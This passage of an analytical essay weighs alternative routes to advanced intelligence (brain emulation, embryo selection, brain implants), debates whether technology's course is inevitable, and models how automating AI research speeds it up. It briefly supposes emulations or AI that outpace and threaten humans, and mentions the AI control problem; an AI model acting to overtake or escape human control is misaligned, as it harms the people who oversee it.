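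The failures show what a wiring diagram lacks. An escape signal reached the fly's giant nerve fibre but not the jumping muscle's motor neuron until the researchers added an electrical connection by hand. In the part of the brain that learns smells, any odour activated 68 per cent of the main cells, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. To fix this, the researchers had to reduce one class of connections to 15 per cent of its measured strength. They knew the right answer from decades of experiments on flies. Nobody could check a human emulation in such detail, because researchers cannot record most of a living human brain neuron by neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has recorded even 90 per cent of a small animal's neurons this way.

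Training a model to behave correctly can hide this kind of gap. In March 2026 the head of the company Eon Systems appeared to confirm that it had uploaded a fruit fly, as Carboncopies recounts. Biologists at the University of Washington replied with *The digital sphinx*, which joined a worm's connectome to a fly's simulated body. They trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two, and the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so the walking is very weak evidence that the brain model is right. Peer reviewers thought the warning was justified but criticised the team for not testing whether a random network would work equally well. One also suggested that the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm. The shuffled network in the study by Minnick and colleagues is the kind of comparison the reviewers wanted.

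Learning may be harder to reproduce than walking. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that most models have synapses of fixed strength, so they cannot form lasting memories. Researchers would like to watch the same synapses for days to find the rules by which they change, but the microscopes with enough resolution destroy the tissue. Small errors in these rules might change an emulated person's emotions and personality but leave the person coherent, as some drugs do.

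### Whether emulation could arrive before AGI

Forecasts of when human brain emulation will arrive differ, and the evidence cannot settle the disagreement. *A path to human autonomy*, an essay on how people might keep pace with AI, predicts the first complete scan of a human brain by the mid-2030s and a working emulation perhaps a couple of years later. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and emulation after that. Even superintelligent researchers would need at least six months, and more likely over a year, to produce an emulation, because laboratory-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, preparing the tissue takes weeks, and a cautious team would want to emulate a mouse first.

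Early emulations would also be expensive. The post calculates that each would need about 20,000 high-end AI processors, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory, at a cost of $40,000 an hour. If it ran at one to five times human speed, an hour's worth of human thought would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, while a senior professional charges perhaps $200. Simpler models of neurons could greatly reduce the cost, but nobody knows how much detail a modeller can leave out before the emulation stops behaving like the person.

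### Embryo selection

Embryo selection could raise intelligence without anyone understanding how the brain works. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose which embryo to implant.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated how much embryo selection might raise IQ. They assumed that the genetic differences between embryos of the same parents have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5). The best of 100 is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which adds only about seven more points.

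| Selection | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 5 generations | Under 65 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 10 generations | Under 130 |

These are upper limits, because the calculation treats the score as a perfect guide to the genetic differences. A real score gives only a fraction of the gain, about 3.5 points for the best of ten embryos if its correlation with those differences is 0.3. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the scores then available. Larger genetic studies have since improved on these, but scores still partly reflect the effect of growing up in a particular family, which does not help to choose between siblings. Scores also work less well for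 people whose ancestry differs from that of the study participants, most of whom had European ancestors.

Parents can already buy such predictions. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were selling them for about $6,000 to $50,000. The customers' children are far too young for anyone to compare their adult abilities with the predictions.

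Forzano and colleagues (2022), writing for the European Society of Human Genetics, called the use of polygenic scores on embryos "unproven" and "unethical". Critics worry that only rich families will be able to afford the test, that parents will feel pressure to use it, and that selection will encourage contempt for people with disabilities. Variants that raise a score may also raise the risk of an illness. By contrast, the philosopher Julian Savulescu has argued that parents have a moral reason to choose the child they expect to have the best life. His argument assumes that parents can predict this reasonably well, but current scores barely allow them to do so for intelligence.

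For the development of AI, the delay matters more than the size of the gain. A child born in 2027 would turn 25 in 2052. Shulman and Bostrom discussed a way to shorten the interval between generations by growing eggs and sperm from the stem cells of selected embryos, combining them in the laboratory and selecting again among the resulting embryos. Biologists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but in humans the technique was still experimental in 2025. Children from the final round of selection would still have to grow up before they could contribute to research.

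### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface translates neural activity into commands for a machine. Surgeons place electrodes on or in the brain, the patient tries to move or speak, and software learns which signals go with which movements or sounds.

Brain implants have restored some speech to people who had lost it. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman with motor neurone disease who produced 62 words a minute from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, although the software got almost a quarter of the words wrong. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) reports 97.5 per cent accuracy for a man who conversed at about 32 words a minute. *A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication* (Littlejohn, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes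 a system that produced a synthetic voice almost as soon as a paralysed woman tried to speak, at about 47 words a minute.

People normally talk at about 160 words a minute, so a healthy person can communicate faster by speaking than through any of these devices. Engineers will probably close the gap, but a faster connection would not necessarily make anyone more intelligent. Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in about a billion bits of information a second through their senses but act on only about ten. Bostrom similarly objected in *Superintelligence* that the eyes already deliver information to the brain very quickly, and the brain needs time to make sense of it. An implant that supplied text faster than a person could understand it would help little, and a person can consult an AI through a screen without brain surgery.

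A more ambitious implant might add memory or connect the brain to artificial circuits that do some of the thinking. Its designers would need to know how the brain represents ideas, and each brain develops its own representations as it learns. Decoding attempted speech is much easier because researchers know which words they asked the patient to say.

### The case for making people more capable

*A path to human autonomy* argues that if AI keeps improving, people must grow to keep up with it, become its powerless wards, or hold technology back by force. It therefore recommends keeping AI as an obedient tool while researchers carefully develop digital people with human values. These digital people could copy themselves, think quickly and improve their own minds. A dangerous AI would then have to overtake them despite their head start, not just outwit ordinary humans.

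A successful emulation would already have human motives, whereas developers have to train an AI to behave well. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* disputes that this would make the emulation more trustworthy. Developers can inspect and test language models much more thoroughly than people, and even a perfect copy of a decent person might change when it found that it could be duplicated or edited. *A path to human autonomy* acknowledges that competition might reward digital people for altering themselves until little of their humanity remained, and that they could then threaten everyone else much as a hostile AI would.

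Emulations might also displace people peacefully. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagined a world in which companies can copy their best emulated workers. Wages fall towards the cost of running another copy, and ordinary people have to live on investments or support from others. This could not happen if emulations cost $40,000 an hour to run, but Hanson assumed they would be much cheaper. The emulations' human memories would not help the people who lost their jobs to them.

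Embryo selection and implants would keep biological people in control for longer, though perhaps only a few of them. People who could pay, or citizens of states that promoted the technology, would probably benefit first. Vinge's worry about an elite therefore applies even if every enhanced person remains entirely human.

Anyone who wants these routes to come first also has to slow AI down. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers how much investing in emulation beforehand would help if there were a worldwide moratorium on AI. Suppose that emulation takes T months, an investment shortens this by Δ months, and the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. The investment makes a difference only if the moratorium would have collapsed during the months saved, which has a probability of about hΔe^(−hT). This probability is highest when h equals 1/T,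 when it is Δ/(eT). The paper's guess is that spending $100 million before AGI would save 0.3 months out of 12, which gives a probability of less than 1 per cent. The guess could easily be wrong, but even if the money saved three months, the probability would be at most about 9 per cent.

### Why these routes may lead back to machines

Bostrom pointed out that several paths could lead to the same destination. If people became more intelligent first, they would do better science and engineering, including AI research, which could hasten the arrival of machine intelligence. A government that supported human enhancement to keep people ahead of machines might end up with better AI researchers.

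The human routes also rely increasingly on AI. Google's neural networks traced neurons for the fly map, and the speech implants of Willett and Card used language models to turn uncertain signals into likely words. Halting all AI research would slow this work too, but halting only the development of general systems might not affect it much.

Bostrom expected emulation research to boost brain-inspired AI. That is less of a concern now that developers have a successful method that needs little new knowledge of the brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that investing $100 million in emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day.

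An emulation is software, and its owner would have reasons to change it. Much of the brain's activity serves functions that abstract work does not need, such as controlling the body. An owner could save money by removing those functions, or by training a smaller neural network to reproduce the emulation's answers. Competition would favour whichever version was cheaper, and after enough changes the product might be closer to an ordinary AI system than to the person whose brain was mapped.

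Even so, it could matter who became more capable first. Bostrom suggested that greater intelligence might help more with controlling AI than with building it, because developers may have to solve the control problem by foresight rather than by learning from repeated failures. On this view, enhanced people might build superintelligence sooner and still build it more safely. Embryo selection would bring this benefit only if the children grew up before superintelligence arrived.

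## Historical evidence on whether technology takes one course

Even if there are several possible routes to advanced AI, people may not be able to choose freely among them. Some discoveries have to come before others, and competition may push every developer towards the most profitable method. Nobody can yet test whether this holds for superintelligence, so writers on both sides argue from the history of other technologies.

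Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that physical constraints and economic incentives ensure humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way, whatever anyone chooses. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way. On this view, AI that replaces workers entirely is inevitable, and people can only decide whether to hasten it or wait for somebody else to build it.

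The three founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. They benefit if engineers believe that refusing to help would change nothing. This is a reason to check their examples carefully, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

### Simultaneous invention

The argument starts from the "tech tree", Barnett and colleagues' term for the way each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or an electric light before learning to generate electricity. People did not design these dependencies. If the tree is fixed, different inventors should often make the same invention at about the same time.

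Inventors working independently have often arrived at the same technology at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that factories still use to make aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both went to the patent office on 14 February 1876 with very similar telephone designs. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who held that independent multiple discovery is the dominant pattern in science and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

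These cases are good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had never lived, people would probably still have had telephones by about the same date. The cases are weaker evidence about whole societies, because the societies were not independent of each other. Hall and Héroult worked independently, but they had learned much the same chemistry, and both lived in industrial countries that wanted cheap aluminium.

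Multiple discoveries can also be common when people miss many of the discoveries open to them. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated this by imagining a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples at random. On average, 368 apples are left untouched, 368 are reached for by one person, and 264 by two or more. Price compared these figures with a collection of 264 multiple discoveries that Merton had studied with Elinor Barber.

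| People who reach the same apple or discovery | Average in Price's example | Merton and Barber's collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Unknown |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four or more | 19 | 34 |

The fit is fairly close for pairs and triplets but less so for larger groups. Price chose the number of people and apples, and other processes could produce similar figures, so the comparison does not prove that discovery is random. It does show that Merton's examples are compatible with more than a third of the available discoveries going unmade at any one time. Other people may make them later, so this is better evidence that discoveries are delayed than that they are never made.

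AI provides an example for each side. Barnett and colleagues infer from the sales of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. On the other side, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (The Guardian, 2025) that the computing power for GPT-2, an earlier model, had existed for more than a decade before OpenAI used it, but people had not known whether such a model was worth training.

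A determinist could reply that GPT-2 required not only computing power but also the transformer, a neural network design that dates only from 2017. That is a fair answer, but it shows a weakness in the claim that inventions follow quickly once the conditions are right. If an invention comes late, a historian can always find another condition that was missing, so the claim is testable only if somebody lists the conditions beforehand.

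### Isolated civilisations

Societies that had no contact with each other provide a better test. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs' civilisation had been developing separately from Europe's for over 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, rectangular street grids, currency, monumental stone buildings, hereditary nobles and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this to evolution, in which vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses separately developed eyes that work like cameras.

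Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* answers the essay section by section. The title refers to the theologian John Calvin, who taught that God decides who will be saved before they are born. Drago thinks technological determinism has a similar appeal because it relieves people of blame for what they build. He recommends AI models that each serve one person, and he has a commercial interest in them because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing such models.

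Drago's best example is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the inventions that separate civilisations all made. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but not on carts. The Maya built raised limestone roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but had no wheeled vehicles. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods on their backs, not to pull carts.

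This shows that people may know of an invention and still not use it in the way that seems obvious. It is weaker evidence against the idea that societies adopt whatever is efficient, since a handcart may have been no better than a porter on a steep path. If so, efficiency depends on local conditions, which makes it harder to predict which technologies a society will adopt.

Drago's other examples show how long a gap can last. Greek craftsmen built a geared machine for astronomical calculations in the second century BC, and nobody built anything similarly complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the method for making Roman concrete for almost two thousand years. Determinists can point out that people eventually recovered both. Drago objects that this makes their theory unfalsifiable, because any missing technology might still appear one day. His objection is right for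 a theory with no time limit, but a determinist could avoid it by setting one.

A fair test would also compare all isolated societies, not only those that came to resemble each other. Spain and the Aztec Empire were both large farming states, so it isn't surprising that both had tax officials. Drago notes that people in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the bureaucratic state and solved coordination problems in other ways.

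### Bans that failed and bans that held

Barnett and colleagues then argue that governments cannot hold back a useful technology for long. Catholic monarchies tried to control the printing press through licences and censorship, but failed to stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip that would have let officials read encrypted messages. Its efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

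Barnett and colleagues discuss two apparent successes in restricting a technology, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that governments could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams worked about as well for nearly the same price. Human cloning, they say, has been feasible for only about a generation, and a country that allowed it would wait decades or longer for any competitive advantage. They conclude more narrowly that people cannot forgo a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, because no conventional weapon is nearly as powerful and many countries developed them despite international efforts to limit their spread.

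Lovely uses nuclear weapons as evidence for restraint. Governments abandoned most of the world's roughly three dozen nuclear programmes, although many analysts in the 1960s and 1970s had feared that every country able to build the bomb would do so. Lovely credits deliberate diplomacy for this, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The number of nuclear weapons has also fallen to less than a fifth of its 1986 peak.

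Both accounts are correct, because one is about whether anyone builds a technology and the other is about how many do. Diplomacy limited the spread of nuclear weapons after several countries had them, and those countries could threaten rivals, protect allies and help enforce the rules. Preventing superintelligence would be harder, because the leading developers would have to be restrained before anyone had finished. The nuclear example is more encouraging for people who only want to limit how many companies or states have superintelligence.

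The table sets out these and other cases that Lovely mentions, along with reasons why they may be a poor guide to AI.

| Technology | Restraint | Result | Difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists banned some experiments in the 1970s, then regulated them | Research continued under rules | Biologists wanted safe research, not permanent abstention |
| Human cloning | Widespread bans and professional disapproval | Nobody is known to have cloned a person | Any competitive advantage would take decades |
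| Nuclear power | Strict regulation and some national bans | Other energy sources took its place | Substitutes were available |
| Nuclear weapons | Treaties and diplomatic pressure | Most national programmes ended | The leading powers already had the weapons |
| Chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer | An international ban, the Montreal Protocol | Industry moved to other chemicals | Substitutes were available |
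| Strong encryption | American export controls | The controls collapsed | Anyone could copy the software |

Lovely also mentions the international bans on biological and chemical weapons. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty but secretly kept a very large programme, so these bans are less reassuring than they look. Such a programme is easier to hide than the supercomputers needed to train the most advanced AI. But a thief can copy a trained model, much as people copied encryption software. Controls on training may therefore be much easier to enforce than controls on copying.

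Drago argues that the rule about overwhelming advantages is circular, because determinists can call a technology's advantages decisive if people develop it and not decisive if they refrain. This is partly unfair, since almost everyone agreed that nuclear weapons offered a decisive advantage before most countries decided whether to build them. The risk of circularity is greater in cases such as nuclear power, where Barnett and colleagues judge the technology's value after seeing what happened to it.

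### From useful tools to full automation

Barnett and colleagues reject the idea that people could still choose what kind of advanced AI to build even if they could not refuse it. Their example is cleaning rooms. An engineer can give a cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm, but someone still has to be in the room. A robot that cleans by itself removes that limit, so a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms without human cleaners. Barnett and colleagues expect the same pattern in virtually every job, with AI helping workers while its abilities are limited and replacing them afterwards.

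The example correctly shows one advantage of automation: it can grow without more people. It leaves out the price and quality of the robots, and customers who prefer a person. Drago thinks tools for workers could stay competitive for a long time. These tools have more individual customers than automation does, so their developers can learn and improve faster. He also expects people who fear losing their jobs to pay well for anything that keeps them employable.

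This argument relied partly on the poor performance of AI agents in 2025, but Anthropic's figures for Claude's share of its research suggest that agents have since improved. The two markets also overlap. A company that sells a general model to help programmers learns from their use of it how to automate more of their work. Drago himself recognises that if many people lose their incomes before good tools for them exist, the customers who were supposed to fund those tools will disappear.

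*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply from someone more inclined to determinism than most people, agrees that the way a society produces things explains much about what it is like. The reply focuses on the Mechanize essay's claim that technology determines how societies turn out. It sets aside the essay's other claim, that a highly automated world would be very good, because the essay spends only a paragraph and a half on it and offers no evidence. Whether full automation would be good matters more if people have any influence over what developers build.

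### Competition as a filter

Barnett and colleagues rely on incentives but do not explain in detail how incentives would make different societies converge. In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism he called "military-economic adaptationism". States and companies try different technologies and different ways of organising people around them. Some combinations make them richer or militarily stronger. Those with weaker combinations copy their rivals, lose business or are conquered. Over time, the surviving societies come to resemble each other in the ways that matter for power, even though people made real choices throughout.

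This version of determinism explains more than the image of a stream because it also suggests when the pressure will weaken. Competition has less effect if rivals are far behind, if the advantage is small or slow to appear, or if competitors can make an agreement and check that others are keeping it. A state can also stick with an inefficient choice for years if nobody can exploit it.

After unifying Japan in the early seventeenth century, the Tokugawa shoguns restricted the manufacture of guns. Far fewer people made them, although historians disagree about how much gun use declined. The shoguns had little to fear from domestic rivals or foreign armies until American warships arrived in 1853, after which Japan rushed to modernise its army and industry. The episode supports Dafoe's mechanism, but it also shows that a society can decline to pursue a powerful technology for about two centuries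 when competition is weak.

The filter can also be slow when competition is strong. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) studied how electricity transformed armed forces through communications, transport, fortifications and weapon controls. They report that electrical innovations took many decades to spread across military branches, and that armed forces benefited most if they could draw on a strong civilian electrical industry. They think AI could plausibly transform militaries in a similar way. If so, a country whose rival adopted AI might not fall behind as quickly as Barnett and colleagues expect, though software can spread faster than power lines.

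Dafoe also pointed out that the answer depends on the scale of analysis. Large patterns over centuries often seem determined, while the details of a decade depend much more on particular people and institutions. Critics of the Mechanize essay who stress individual decisions are usually looking at the smaller scale. One such decision came on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning a false alarm and did not report an attack, which may have prevented a nuclear war.

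Petrov's decision shows that human choices can make a difference, since a nuclear war could have set technology back by generations. It does not show that small events lead surviving societies to develop different technologies. Small events may change the details without changing the overall course, just as small disturbances can greatly change the weather but winter still follows autumn. To refute determinism about technology, a critic would have to show that chance events changed which technology prevailed and that competition did not later correct the result.

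The atomic bomb itself comes closer to doing this. Lovely argues that the United States built it during the Second World War because it mistakenly believed Germany was ahead. He quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who thinks it is unclear when, or possibly even whether, anyone would otherwise have built one. Nobody can check this, and the Soviet Union might have funded such a project during the Cold War. The case also shows that competition can push people towards a technology even when their rival is not close to it.

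### How an early lead can become permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur used a simple model in 1989 to show that competition among technologies does not always select the best one. Two new technologies, A and B, compete for buyers, who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the buyers value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half do the reverse. Each purchase of a technology adds 1 to its value for later buyers, because a popular technology gets more improvements, trained users and compatible products.

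The first buyer picks a favourite. Later choices depend on how many more buyers one technology has than the other. The table shows what happens as A gets ahead. It counts only the lead, because earlier purchases that cancel out add equally to both technologies.

| A's lead | Value to a buyer who prefers A | Value to a buyer who prefers B | What the buyer who prefers B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A 10, B 8 | A 8, B 10 | Chooses B |
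| 1 | A 11, B 8 | A 9, B 10 | Chooses B |
| 2 | A 12, B 8 | A 10, B 10 | Has no reason to prefer either |
| 3 | A 13, B 8 | A 11, B 10 | Chooses A |

Once either technology leads by three, everyone chooses it, so its lead can only grow. If buyers choose their original favourite when both technologies are worth the same to them, the market locks in after nine buyers on average. There is a one in four chance that the first three buyers are of the same type, in which case it locks in after three. Nobody could predict the winner from buyers' preferences or the products' quality, because these are perfectly balanced at the start. Without the bonus for earlier purchases, each group would keep buying its favourite and both technologies would survive.

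A technology can win even if its rival would have become much better. Suppose that each purchase of B adds 1.5 to its value and everything else stays the same. If the first three buyers all prefer A, a buyer who prefers B will then value A at 11 and B at 10, so the market still locks in to A. After a hundred purchases, A is worth 108 or 110 to the next buyer, depending on the buyer's type, while B would have been worth 158 or 160 after as many purchases. The first three buyers all prefer A one time in eight, so the worse outcome is not very unlikely.

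Arthur gave the example of nuclear reactors. The American navy chose reactors cooled by ordinary water for its submarines, and the resulting experience helped this design dominate civilian power stations, even though some engineers believed that other designs could have been better. The dominance of water-cooled reactors therefore does not prove that no other efficient design was possible.

The model's assumptions limit how widely it applies. In the model, nobody owns either technology, so nobody sells B at a loss to win early buyers and profit later. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that this is a serious omission, because a much better alternative gives someone a reason to pay for the switch. They also questioned whether typists lost much by keeping the QWERTY keyboard. Harmful lock-in is most likely when the alternative needs large investments before anyone can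 know how good it is. Genewein and colleagues warned that this may be true of new kinds of AI.

Governments can also use the process that Arthur described. Drago points to renewable energy, which governments subsidised while it cost more than fossil fuels. Solar panels became cheaper as manufacturers produced more of them, until they could compete on price. He considers this a case of differential technological development, the deliberate speeding up of safer technologies. It is good evidence that people can change which technology becomes competitive, but weaker evidence that they can displace an established one quickly, because fossil fuels still account for 82 per cent of the world's energy production, according to Lovely.

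### Whether AI's present form was an accident

The computer scientist Sara Hooker applied a similar idea to AI in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. She argued that a research idea may win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Researchers had most of the main ideas behind today's neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poorly suited to running them. Graphics processors, developed mainly for video games, could do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did a comparable job with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

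Success then attracted investment in more suitable hardware. Google designed its own chips for neural networks, and other companies improved their software for graphics processors. A researcher whose idea runs badly on these chips must now compete with methods that have had years of specialised engineering. This resembles Arthur's bonus for earlier adopters, except that companies own the hardware and can decide to back a rival method.

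Chance may have affected when neural networks succeeded more than whether they would. Graphics processors were available because people liked video games, but there are also physical reasons to do many calculations in parallel. Without the games industry, someone might still have built similar chips, perhaps ten or twenty years later. Hooker's argument matters more for methods that never had suitable hardware, because nobody knows how well they would have worked.

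Leading American and Chinese AI companies both build large neural networks with the transformer design, which Google researchers published. Developers in both countries read the same papers and often use similar chips. Their use of the same design is therefore much weaker evidence that only one design is efficient than the same invention by two civilisations that had never met would be.

In *The AI We Deserve*, a 2024 essay in Boston Review, the writer Evgeny Morozov argued that American military funding during the Cold War encouraged a narrow idea of intelligence as the efficient pursuit of fixed goals. As an alternative, he described a small laboratory that the psychiatrist Warren Brodey helped run in Boston in the late 1960s. Its members experimented with responsive environments and materials meant to help people discover new skills and purposes, instead of completing tasks for them.

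Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, point to a long tradition of technology that supports human creativity and cooperation. Licklider's idea of a partnership between people and computers belongs to this tradition. Siddarth and colleagues object that the dominant vision of AI measures success by how well machines imitate or outperform people, and tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite.

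These histories show that researchers had other aims and that funding influenced which aims received attention. Brodey's laboratory was too small and short-lived to establish whether the alternatives would have been equally powerful. Competition might also have brought military planners or companies back to automation after a few decades. Morozov's case is stronger as an argument about purpose, because people who wanted something other than maximum efficiency might have been satisfied with a less efficient technology.

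### Disagreements about history itself

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the wider dispute about whether AGI will transform society is mainly about philosophies of history. Their study predates the Mechanize essay, but it helps explain why people read the same historical record so differently. They distinguish "transformationalists", who expect profound change, from "skeptics", who doubt it. Each group includes people who are certain and people who speak only of probabilities. Three questions divide the groups: whether a non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether progress will accelerate, stay steady or stall.

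Technological progress accelerates if new ideas overcome obstacles faster than new obstacles appear, and stalls if obstacles multiply faster. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects acceleration because each technology helps people build the next. Theodore Modis, a forecaster, replies that anything subject to competition eventually meets a limit and follows an S-curve, which rises quickly and then flattens.

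Past data often cannot settle whether growth will continue exponentially or level off. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate is r(1 − x/K), where r is the initial rate, x is the present level and K is the ceiling. The growth rate is still 99 per cent of r when x is 1 per cent of K, and 90 per cent of r when x is 10 per cent of K. It falls to half of r only when x is halfway to the ceiling. Noisy data from the early part of the curve will therefore fit both an S-curve and an unlimited exponential.

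Forecasters have made mistakes both in predicting unlimited acceleration and in predicting when growth would level off. Fisher and Severini recall that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated a law of technological acceleration from the growth of coal production, and expected progress to approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Modis predicted that internet use in the United States would level off at about 72 per cent of the population. It has since passed 90 per cent. His S-curve was sensible, because no more than 100 per cent of people can use the internet, but he could not tell at what level use would stop growing.

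Fisher and Severini are persuasive about forecasts that cover centuries, but their argument is weaker support for the claim that no evidence can bear on the dispute. Mechanize needs to show only that machines can do paid work as well as people and more cheaply, not that they can have genuine intelligence. Employers can check this job by job. Evidence from AI already in use can therefore narrow the disagreement, even though it cannot show where progress will end.

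They also warn that believing a technology is inevitable can help bring it about. A company that expects somebody to build AGI has a strong reason to build it first, and its investment then persuades others that AGI is coming. The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing in Prospect (2025), complained that almost everyone in the industry already sees this future as inevitable. The effect is plausible, but belief probably isn't the only cause of the investment. Companies also see large and growing revenues from AI, which would attract investors even if they had no opinion about whether AGI is inevitable.

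### Missing cases and the value of delay

Historians also have difficulty judging how many paths were open. Patents, companies and surviving machines record what people built, but an idea that nobody funded may have left only a few notes, or nothing at all. Researchers can therefore count inventions that several people made but not workable inventions that nobody attempted, which biases the evidence towards determinism.

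Selection bias also favors the opponents of determinism. People mostly remember dramatic cases of restraint, such as treaties and moratoria, and a technology that was developed despite a weak rule makes a less interesting story. Barnett and colleagues choose bans that failed, Lovely chooses campaigns that worked, and neither shows how common such cases are. A better study would start with technologies that experts once considered feasible and highly advantageous, then record how many were developed, how long that took and who tried to stop it.

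Even that study would be hard to apply to AI. If AI can take over research itself, a lead of a few months could matter much more than it did for aluminium or the telephone. Lock-in might then happen sooner than Arthur's examples suggest, and rivals would have less time to correct a bad choice. But governments can see this possibility in advance, whereas the British officials who tried to keep machine designs at home mostly could not foresee the technologies that followed.

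Lovely and Drago both ask why anyone who believes AI is inevitable would try to persuade others to build it. Barnett and colleagues can answer this consistently, because they think full automation is inevitable but could come sooner or later, and they want to bring it forward so that people benefit sooner from new medicines and greater wealth. This answer concedes a good deal to their critics, because if some people can hasten full automation, others can presumably delay it.

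Drago thinks that people's choices have already brought general AI decades closer. He cites Google's decision to publish the transformer design, the founding of OpenAI as a non-profit with donors who did not expect a return, and the release of ChatGPT, which few people at OpenAI expected to succeed. Nobody can measure the effect of these choices, and other companies might have made similar ones a few years later. But even a few years would matter if governments needed that time to prepare.

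Lovely emphasises how much depends on whether AGI arrives in five, 20 or 100 years. Barnett's own forecasts support Lovely's point. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett guessed that wages had a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100 years. Most people working today will have retired before the 100 years are up. A delay of several decades could therefore spare them that loss of wages, though some would also die of illnesses that faster progress might have cured.

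## Economic models of AI research with fewer people

How much time a delay would gain depends partly on how fast AI could improve once it did its own research, and on how much human researchers would slow it down. Economists have adapted their models of economic growth to study this. These models can't reliably predict dates, but they help economists work out what would make progress speed up or die away.

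### How one human task holds back the rest

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to eight, but people still need 20 days for the rest. The project now takes 28 days, so it is about 3.6 times as fast as before. In general, if p is the share of the work that AI does and s is how many times faster it does it,

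speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even if AI did its part of a 100-day project instantly, the remaining work would still take 20 days, so AI could make the project at most five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law and use it to calculate the benefit of running part of a program on many processors.

| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instantaneous |
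|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

The same arithmetic explains why there is so much to gain from automating the last human task. Suppose AI works 100 times faster than people. If people still do half the work, automating another 1 per cent of the total makes the project about 2 per cent faster. If they do only the last 1 per cent, automating it doubles the project's speed. Genewein and colleagues expect this pressure to automate the remaining human tasks, and the same reasoning lies behind Barnett and colleagues' cleaning robots.

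A large reward for automating the last task does not make it easy to automate. It is probably last because it is hard, and the people who do it can ask for high pay until it is automated. *Notes*, a collection of informal research updates from the AI testing organisation METR, includes a simple model by Thomas Kwa that predicts 99 per cent automation of AI research and development in about 2032. If that meant 99 per cent of working time, the remaining 1 per cent would still limit the speed-up to a factor of 100.

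### Substitutes and complements

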